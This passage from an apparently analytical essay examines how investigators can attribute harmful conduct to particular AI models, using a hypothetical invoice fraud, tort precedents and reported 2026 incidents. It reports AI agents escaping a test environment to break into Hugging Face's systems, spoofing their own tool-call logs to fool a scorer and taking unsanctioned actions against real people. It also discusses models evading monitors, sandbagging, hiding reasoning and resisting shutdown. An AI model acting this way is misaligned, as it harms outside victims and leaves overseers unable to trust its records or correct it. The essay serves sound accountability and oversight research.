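- It decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

The best method for naming the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5 percent of the time, while the best accuracy for naming the step where the error occurred was 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, possibly because an agent's general role in a failure is easier to see that way. Reading step by step worked better for finding the exact error.

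Later methods have improved on this. RAFFLES (2025), in which a language model proposes a faulty step and others check the reasoning, identified both the correct agent and the correct step in over 43 percent of the logs from automatically assembled systems, compared with a previous best of 16.6 percent. On logs from hand-built systems, which tend to be longer, it identified both in just over 20 percent. That accuracy would help an engineer decide where to start looking, but it would hardly support a regulator's finding against Developer 2.

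The benchmark is also only a proxy for harmful conduct. The operator told the invoice system to maximise collected receivables, and it collected $1.2 billion, so it succeeded at its task. A tool that looks for the mistake that prevented success would have no such mistake to find, and might instead pick out the customers who never paid.

The benchmark's labels also allow for only one decisive error by one agent, whereas A and B may both have contributed. Its logs are honest and complete, which a fraudster's may not be. Several agents in a system often run the same model with different instructions, so identifying the agent doesn't necessarily identify the model, or vice versa. Better accuracy on the benchmark wouldn't remove any of these problems.

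### Why reruns differ

Investigators can test a theory about which step was decisive by running the system again. If B sends the false invoices again when given A's list, but not when someone adds the delivery records, that supports the theory. But the same model with the same prompt and settings may behave differently the second time.

Some of this randomness is deliberate. Models usually choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. Even then, small rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of other customers' requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, these errors can change which one the model chooses.

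Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025. They set an open-weight Qwen model to a temperature of zero, asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 answers were the same.

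An agent has many more opportunities to diverge, because each choice affects what it sees next. Customers may also reply differently, websites may change, and the email provider may have updated its tool. A single rerun without a theft is therefore poor evidence that B didn't send the original invoices. With enough reruns, investigators can estimate how often a system steals under particular conditions.

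#### How many runs are enough

Suppose investigators want to compare two versions of the system, in which the chances of theft are p₁ and p₂. A standard rough formula for the number of runs needed of each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

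With A as the planner, the chance of theft given earlier was 0.62 with B, 0.10 with a weak invoicing model, and 0.60 with a rival frontier model. By the formula, comparing B with the weak model takes 7.84 × 0.3256 / 0.2704, or about ten runs of each. Comparing B with the rival takes 7.84 × 0.4756 / 0.0004, or about 9,300 runs of each. If each run cost $50 in computing, the second comparison would cost about $930,000.

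The formula is too optimistic for very small samples. With ten runs of each version, a typical result would be six thefts against one, which has a p-value of about 0.057 on an exact test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Twenty or thirty runs of each would be safer and still cost little. The choice of baseline is a legal question, but it also determines whether anyone can afford the runs needed to answer it. The runs also need to be independent. If they all share a simulated market with the same unusual customer, thousands of runs will only show very precisely how the versions behave with that customer.

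### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to do much of this work on a real attack. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with a benchmark called ExploitGym when some of the agents escaped their test environment. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

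Matching records from OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on July 19 led its staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed the next day that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. This was persuasive evidence of where the attack came from, but many agents shared the credentials and server name, so these could not identify the model that had used them.

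OpenAI attributes the intrusion to two models. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for the main chain of compromises. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, did less. But one agent using Sol ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and two others read rows from private or protected datasets. One of those two used a credential it found on a message board the agents had set up to communicate.

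#### What the outside investigators could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partly independent check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

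METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the internal model and about 5 percent, or 35 of the 700, ran Sol. The investigators could not rule out a small amount of activity by other models. The percentages are based on the number of agents rather than what they achieved, so they would be a poor measure of Sol's contribution to the damage.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for access to the records. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with METR, supplied the datasets and could redact the final report, though METR says the unexplained redactions were not important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't rerun the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what it had done, but they couldn't test what it would have done if, for example,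 no message board had existed.

The first datasets were badly incomplete. By the end of the first visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test their coverage, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI later found six, and estimated from a larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

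OpenAI then gave METR 1,196 transcripts, including some it already had. They were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol. Using these, METR traced 93 of a new sample of 100 messages to the exact tool call and another six to a probable author. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, METR's account of who did what would have been based on a minority of the relevant agents.

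#### Clocks, gaps and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in a reply from a website. When the investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times and tried to predict them, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These estimates are accurate enough to establish the general order of events, but not always to determine which of two agents acted first.

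Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, often because a reset had returned an agent's environment and memory to an earlier state. One agent found messages it had written and noted that it didn't remember sending them. A program started by another agent was still posting messages about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. The transcript might have been cut short, or the program might have kept running after the agent stopped.

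Some entries were false, which is the most troubling finding for attribution. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had interfered with the recording of their own tool calls. In one test, the displayed command should have returned "REAL", but it never ran, and the output was "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. Still, they show that a trace can accurately record what a model wrote while being wrong about what the computer did. Only a separate record, such as the victim's server logs, would reveal the difference.

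The message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and thinks it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy.

METR also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. It used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, mostly to run agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It would have been better to use a different developer's model, at least for a sample of the same transcripts.

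The remaining uncertainty about the two models matters less under SB 53 because both belonged to OpenAI. On July 19, in what OpenAI treats as a separate incident from the Hugging Face intrusion, agents running a third OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. A log that began that day would make the third model look solely responsible for access that depended on the earlier agents' work.

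### The AISI incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it much easier to assign conduct to models when its own tests went wrong in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and assigned 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the two models belonged to different companies, so the assignment would matter to both.

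AISI could be this precise because it had chosen the model for each run. When its staff found an action in a transcript, they knew which model had produced it, as long as the developers had supplied the versions AISI asked for. AISI also had only 122 runs to review, and it used both automated scanning and expert reading. GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, would have seen something different. In the most serious case, one agent created several false identities and used them to support each other, so the victim's records suggested several people, although the trace contained a single agent.

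The totals are less useful for comparing the models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and Sol for 35, and both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in nine of Mythos 5's runs (21 percent) and one of Sol's (3 percent). An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference, which would normally count as evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave under these conditions.

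However, that calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI's count is good evidence of which model took each action, but when an agent used an account from an earlier run, its actions depended partly on the agent that had created the account.

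## What evidence can show about a model's mental state

A trace can show that Model A planned the invoice theft and Model B sent the invoices, but it may not show what either model knew or was trying to do. This matters if SB 53's comparison with a human includes the human's state of mind. Here, "mental state" means the information a model has about its situation and how that information guides its conduct. The autonomous-conduct prong does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

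An investigator might try to prove any of four things:

- The model represented a fact, such as that the goods never shipped.
- It expected an outcome, such as that the customers would pay anyway.
- It acted in order to bring that outcome about.
- It disregarded a known risk, such as signs that the orders might be fictitious.

Evidence of one mental state may not be evidence of another. A had the delivery records in its input, but a long input contains many facts that have no effect on the output. Someone can also expect a result without intending it, as a dentist expects to cause some pain but does not drill in order to cause it. Proof that B ignored a warning sign would probably not be enough for theft by false pretense, which requires knowledge and intent. Similar proof could be enough for murder in California, where malice can include conscious disregard for human life.

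### A counterfactual account of intention

One way to define intention is to consider what an agent would do if the outcome no longer depended on it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this precise. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if, for some set O′ that includes O:

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a*′) when O′ stays as *a* would have left it

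EU is expected utility, which measures how good the agent expects the results to be, given its beliefs and preferences. The alternatives *a*′ come from a chosen list of other actions the agent could have taken. O′ must also contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects that gave the agent no reason to act.

Suppose A can either bill only for genuine debts, which brings in $100 million, or also bill for undelivered goods, which brings in another $1.2 billion. A values each $1 million collected at 1 and subtracts 1 for the extra work, so the fraudulent plan is worth 1,299. The table shows the value of honest billing when something the fraud would have achieved happens anyway.

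| What happens anyway | Value of honest billing | Did A intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | |
| The operator receives the extra $1.2 billion | 1,300 | Yes |
| The customers believe they owe the extra money, and so pay it | 1,300 | Yes, as a means |
| The customers become $1.2 billion poorer, but the operator gains nothing | 100 | No |

The last row may look odd, since the complaint is entirely about the customers' loss. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains a similar case. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if someone had already wrecked the car, so he did not intend to destroy it. Lawyers call intent in this sense direct intent. The law sometimes also accepts indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects. A's case doesn't depend on indirect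 intent, because A intended the deception itself.

B is different because intention depends on the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis killed the man he wanted to kill, but he did not intend to do it that way. B may well intend the customers to pay, but its inputs describe the debts as real, so from B's point of view there is no deception to intend.

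If a customer complains and B keeps sending invoices, B now has the relevant information, but it may know of the fraud without directly intending it. For example, if B is only trying to finish A's list, it would send the invoices whether or not anyone believed them, and the customers' false belief would be a side effect.

The result can also depend on which alternatives the investigator includes. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Likewise, A intended to collect the full $1.3 billion if the alternative was sending no bills, but only the extra $1.2 billion if the alternative was billing honestly.

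Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. Like Chockler and Halpern, they allow an assessor to base blame on what an agent should have believed. B could therefore be criticized for never seeking proof of delivery, even if it neither knew of the fraud nor intended it.

### Testing intention through behaviour

Nobody can look up A's utility function, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of intention that needs only behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes course when that outcome is guaranteed.

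One way to test whether a model is acting to bring about an outcome is to provide that outcome and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers tried this on a video-game agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so collecting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. A version trained with coins in many places did change course. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped dropping hints once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

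Another of their tests had a much less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues give two readings, both of which fit these outputs. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user how to make one. Or it may have understood all along, and given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was explicitly mentioned.

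Investigators could run a similar test on A by adding a notice that an insurer will pay the operator the same $1.2 billion whether or not the false invoices go out. If A drops the invoices, that suggests it proposed them for the money. But the notice might also make A suspect an audit, so the investigators should include a control, such as a notice from the same insurer about an unrelated payment. If A drops the invoices after that notice too, the money did not make the difference.

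Even with good controls, the behavioural definition matches the definition based on beliefs only for an agent that always picks the best option and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Under the behavioural definition, a model that keeps sending invoices out of something like habit would seem not to want the money, even if it did.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can support | Main rival explanation |
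|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model represented a fact or considered a plan | The text did not drive the action, or it omits what did |
| Statements to other agents | The model could use a fact or goal to influence another agent | It was repeating an instruction or saying whatever would persuade |
| Concealment | The model expected an observer to react badly | It saw nothing worth reporting |
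| Behaviour under changed prompts | The conduct depended on a particular outcome or instruction | The new wording changed something else as well |
| Later explanations | The model can give an account that fits the record | It is working out its reasons from the record, as an outsider would |
| Internal activations | The information was present when the model acted | The information was present but had no effect |

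Statements to other agents are useful evidence because they show a model using information. METR reports that during the Hugging Face attack, some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruiter argued in a message that the recipient had nothing to lose because it could no longer score. The recruiter had evidently considered the recipient's position, but it may not have believed its own argument.

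Omissions are harder to interpret than active concealment. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses an experiment in which a model acted as an assistant at a fictional electric-car company. When asked, the model wrote positive comments about the company's research. An auditor then asked about unethical requests, and the model did not mention that one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have considered the request unethical. The same doubt would apply if B never told anyone about a customer's complaint.

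A model that deliberately conceals its conduct may be hiding it from only one observer. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, never people. This supports the claim that they expected the scorer to disqualify them, but it is much weaker evidence that they expected OpenAI's staff to object.

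A model's later explanation is probably the weakest of the six. If investigators show A its old transcript and ask why it proposed the invoices, A reads the transcript much as anyone else would. Investigators could give the same transcript to a model that had no part in the theft. If that model offers the same explanation, A's answer adds almost nothing to the transcript.

### How far to trust a chain of thought

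An explicit statement such as "the goods never shipped, but the customers won't check" would be the most persuasive evidence in the invoice case. Experiments give mixed results on how often models disclose what influenced them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, is the best-known test of whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

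Summerfield and colleagues object that such tests have no clear baseline, because nobody knows how often a model with nothing to hide should mention a hint. Their objection is a good reason not to call the omissions deceptive, but it doesn't help an investigator tell whether a model's silence about an influence means the influence was absent.

Other results vary widely:

- Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.
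- *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.
- *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. One sign of it is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

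A low disclosure rate mainly makes a model's silence weaker evidence that it didn't know something. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50 percent chance that A knew of the fraud, and that A would admit this in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time if it knew and never if it didn't. A chain of thought with no admission then reduces the chance only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43 percent. With a disclosure rate of 59 percent, it falls to about 29 percent. These rates come from quiz questions and might be quite different for fraud.

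An admission is stronger evidence, but the investigator still has to establish that the reasoning affected the action. One test is to edit the chain of thought and let the model continue. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Similarly, Fish and colleagues replaced a pricing agent's plan, and its prices changed. If A still proposes the false invoices after the investigator deletes the incriminating sentence, that sentence may only have commented on a decision A reached some other way.

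#### GPT-6 Astra

Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) states that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning, is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

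The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

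Astra may therefore misbehave less often than Sol but leave less evidence when it does. If A were Astra, a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct would be weaker evidence of innocence than the same text from Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One clear advantage they have over a later interview is that investigators with the exact weights and the recorded text can recompute them months afterwards, apart from small rounding differences.

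A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Investigators could train one on A's activations for orders that did and did not ship, then apply it to the activations from when A wrote its list. A positive result would suggest that information about delivery was present in A then. Like the provenance tests, though, a probe would produce some false positives.

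Even a probe that separates fictitious orders from real ones would not prove that A recognised its own list as fictitious, especially if the probe was trained on examples that looked very different from A's accounts. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. An image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without having any information about whether its own computer is indoors.

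Changing the activations provides better evidence that the information mattered. Wang and colleagues, for example, strengthened and weakened a feature in GPT-4o associated with toxic characters. In the invoice case, investigators could suppress the information about delivery and see whether A still proposes the same customers. They should also make random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might disrupt a complicated plan. These tests require access to the weights, so if A is a hosted model, investigators need Developer 1's cooperation.

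### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 investigation by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested the simpler explanation that the instructions did not make clear which command had priority.

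Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, so even looking around first counted as noncompliance. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs that complied |
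|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clear instruction, in 500 runs each. The version with the replacement model was a sensible test of the rival explanation, because a survival drive should have been strongest there. The resistance disappeared in the last version, which removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down.

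The clear instruction also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped, believing that this was how to comply. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore be unrelated to priorities. Gemini also often suspected a trick, so it may not have believed that anyone was about to replace it. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent.

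Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not end it. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and also found it less effective. The team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

A commenter on the post argued that ambiguity did not explain the model's behavior. In the commenter's view, the model works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and explicit orders merely outweigh that reasoning. Someone replied that the results were evidence only that the model avoids shutdown to finish an assigned task, not that it has a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

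Ward and colleagues' account makes the disagreement look smaller. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off because it could not otherwise fetch the coffee. The robot intends to stay on, but only as a means of fetching the coffee. Gemini's behaviour fits this pattern, since it stopped resisting once the task was complete. Ambiguous instructions can explain why a model adopted a goal, but what it does to pursue that goal is still intentional. The same applies to the operator's instruction to maximise collected receivables. An employee who misunderstood such an instruction and knowingly sent false invoices would still have intended to deceive the customers.

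### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to take the answer keys. In early coverage, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described them as breaking in to steal solutions to a benchmark.

Several pieces of evidence support this. The agents had found a general way to produce the correct answers days before the attack, so answer keys would have been little extra help. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and their reasoning and messages focused on getting past that check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but as with Louis and his uncle, the agents' intentions depended on their beliefs, even false ones.

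The agents' chains of thought are also more credible because the agents generally seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. This reasoning is good evidence that they represented the relevant facts, but weaker evidence of why they acted.

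METR could not test the other explanations the way the Google DeepMind team did. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. A shared wish to beat the scorer would explain this, but so would a habit of following requests. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, but the scope METR had agreed to did not allow it to investigate further. With access to the main model, investigators could have removed the requests from other agents, or told an agent that the scorer looked only at the answer. If the agent then lost interest in Hugging Face, METR's explanation would be much stronger.

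Google DeepMind's investigation shows fairly convincingly what changed the models' behaviour, but it used an artificial test that Gemini often suspected was a trick. METR investigated a real attack, but its account of the motive depends on interpreting what the agents wrote and did.

### Whether mental language goes beyond the evidence

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think researchers have been too quick to use words like "intend" and "pretend" about AI models. They compare studies of AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had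 been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of AI models lack a proper control, and that some tell a model to underperform and then treat its obedience as strategic. Others set up a dramatic conflict between two instructions when an ordinary one, such as a conflict over which dessert to recommend, would test the same thing. They also argue that a model has no single identity to which an intention could belong, because it can play many roles, like an actor who plays a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

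Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition offers a reply. To say that A intended to deceive the customers is to predict that A would drop the false invoices if the money came in anyway, and would probably look for another method if B refused to send them. The claim is useful if these predictions come true, whatever A's internal workings. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to infer states from behaviour in this functional sense, but deny that many of the findings justify mental-state language.

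This reply seems right, but prediction alone is a low standard for attributing intent. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, so it could count as intending warmth under the behavioural definition. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A court would want more than one successful prediction, preferably in situations where a simpler explanation would lead to a different prediction.

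The comparison with an actor also helps Developer 1 less than it seems to, because an actor who sent real invoices and collected real money while in character would still know that the goods had never shipped. Role-play is a much stronger objection to the broader claim that A would steal in another job with different instructions.

### Why the evidence does not transfer

Findings about one model's mental state may be wrong for another model in the same run. A and B received different information, and their developers trained them differently. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the thirteen models Palisade tested, in more than 100,000 trials, differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown. Proof that A understood the fraud therefore doesn't establish that B did, even if B's conduct looks just as suspicious.

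A derivative such as B2 also needs its own tests, because even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's conduct broadly. Even if Developer 2 showed that B never knowingly sends false invoices, that could be very weak evidence about B2. A probe trained on B's activations might also be inaccurate on B2's.

Identical weights are not enough to show that two instances had the same knowledge or aims. Much of what a model knows in a particular run comes from its prompt, so a copy of A without the delivery records in its prompt would not know that the goods never shipped. Aims can also change with the prompt, as when a few sentences raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 percent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that judged the activity at Hugging Face malicious and decided not to take part, although hundreds of other agents had joined.

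Investigators can learn a lot by rerunning the same weights on the same input, which recreates the original conditions except for chance. But a motive that is common among a group of agents may be absent in some of them. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran OpenAI's internal model, so a motive could appear in most agents' reasoning but in none of the few that ran Sol. An investigator would have to find the motive in Sol's own transcripts before attributing it to Sol.

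## Rules for cases where the evidence does not single out one model

Careful investigators may still be unable to name one model. The operator may have deleted the trace, or the trace may survive and show that two companies' models each carried out part of the harmful conduct. Someone still has to report the incident, and the victims want compensation. Legislators can decide in advance which companies are responsible for the harm in such cases.

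### Five possible rules

A law could place responsibility on the developer of the model that acted last, the developer of the model that planned the harm, every developer whose model contributed materially, or the operator who assembled the system. It could also divide responsibility in proportion to each model's contribution.

The table applies these rules to three cases. The first is the original invoice example. In the second, a company fine-tunes the open-weight version of B with 5×10^25 operations, and an operator runs the resulting model alone until it has stolen $1.2 billion. In the third, agents from four developers each take $300 million through the same payment service, and none of them instructs another.

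| Rule | Invoice example | 5×10^25 fine-tune | Four-developer event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | Developer 2 | The modifier | Each developer, for $300 million |
| Planner | Developer 1 | The modifier | Each developer, for $300 million |
| Every material contributor | Developers 1 and 2 | The modifier and Developer 2 | All four, for the whole event |
| Operator | The operator | The operator | Each of the four operators, for $300 million |
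| Proportional | Developer 1 for $480 million, Developer 2 for $720 million | The modifier and Developer 2, in shares that depend on the baseline | Each developer, for $300 million |

The amounts for the invoice example use the Shapley shares calculated earlier, 0.24 for A and 0.36 for B.

The last-actor rule is the easiest to apply, since an email provider's log and one developer's log may be enough. But it gives operators a reason to assign the final tool call to a small model or a script, and Developer 1 escapes responsibility although its model devised the fraud. Under the planner rule, Developer 2 escapes responsibility instead, so it has little reason to make B ask for proof of delivery. The planner rule also depends heavily on the trace, and it benefits developers whose models leave no clear plan, perhaps because the models list ten options and recommend none.

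Both rules trace the fine-tune only to the modifier, which is probably not a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report under SB 53. The contributor rule also covers Developer 2. It is the only one of the five that clearly treats the four thefts as one loss of $1.2 billion rather than four losses below SB 53's threshold. But the rule is all or nothing. If Developer 2 halved B's contribution from 0.52 to 0.26, B would still contribute materially, and Developer 2 would get no credit for the improvement.

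There is a good case for the operator rule because the operator chose the models and could have put a clerk between B and the email tool. The rule rewards such precautions. But developers would escape liability even if their models committed fraud in ordinary use, and an operator with few assets could never repay $1.2 billion. Also, in the four-developer event, no operator assembled the combination.

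Proportional responsibility rewards safer models in principle, and no contributor escapes it completely. But somebody has to choose a baseline and pay for enough reruns to measure each model's share. Victims also lose part of their compensation if one of the companies is bankrupt.

### Tort cases with an unknown cause

Courts have faced a similar choice when an injured person could prove that several people were careless but not which of them caused the injury. In the California Supreme Court's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired at a bird in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers. A pellet hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun had fired it. The court required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury, since both might have escaped liability if Summers had needed to identify the right one. Neither did, so the court held both liable for the whole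 injury.

The decision depends on two facts. Both men were negligent towards Summers, and nobody else could have fired the shot.

In an AI version of *Summers*, suppose the scaffold sends planning tasks to A or to a standby model, D, depending on which is less busy. One of the two planned the fraud, but the operator has deleted the trace. If the defrauded customers can prove that both developers released their models carelessly, *Summers* would require each developer to show that its model wasn't the planner. If only Developer 1 was careless, the reasoning fails because the customers would no longer be choosing between two wrongdoers. They don't need *Summers* in the original invoice example, since A and B both helped to cause the loss.

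In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court extended the idea to a much larger group. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother, many years earlier, had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's pills. Only five were before the court, so there was a real chance that none of the five had made them.

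The court allowed her claim, provided that the companies had made the drug from an identical formula, it was not Sindell's fault that she could not identify the maker, and she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born. Three of the seven judges dissented, partly because a company might have to pay for an injury it probably had nothing to do with.

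If three developers supplied 50, 30 and 10 percent of the models that could have planned a $1.2 billion theft, they would pay $600 million, $360 million and $120 million, and the victims would bear the remaining $120 million. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court confirmed that victims cannot collect one company's share from another in such cases.

*Sindell* fits AI models badly because models from different companies are not identical products. If a model with 10 percent of the market is ten times as likely to invent debts as its rivals, it creates more expected fraud than the other 90 percent combined, but its developer would pay only a tenth of the damages. Under *Brown*, a plaintiff relying on market share also cannot sue for fraud, because fraud requires proof of what a particular defendant knew or intended. The customers in the invoice example could still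 sue for negligence.

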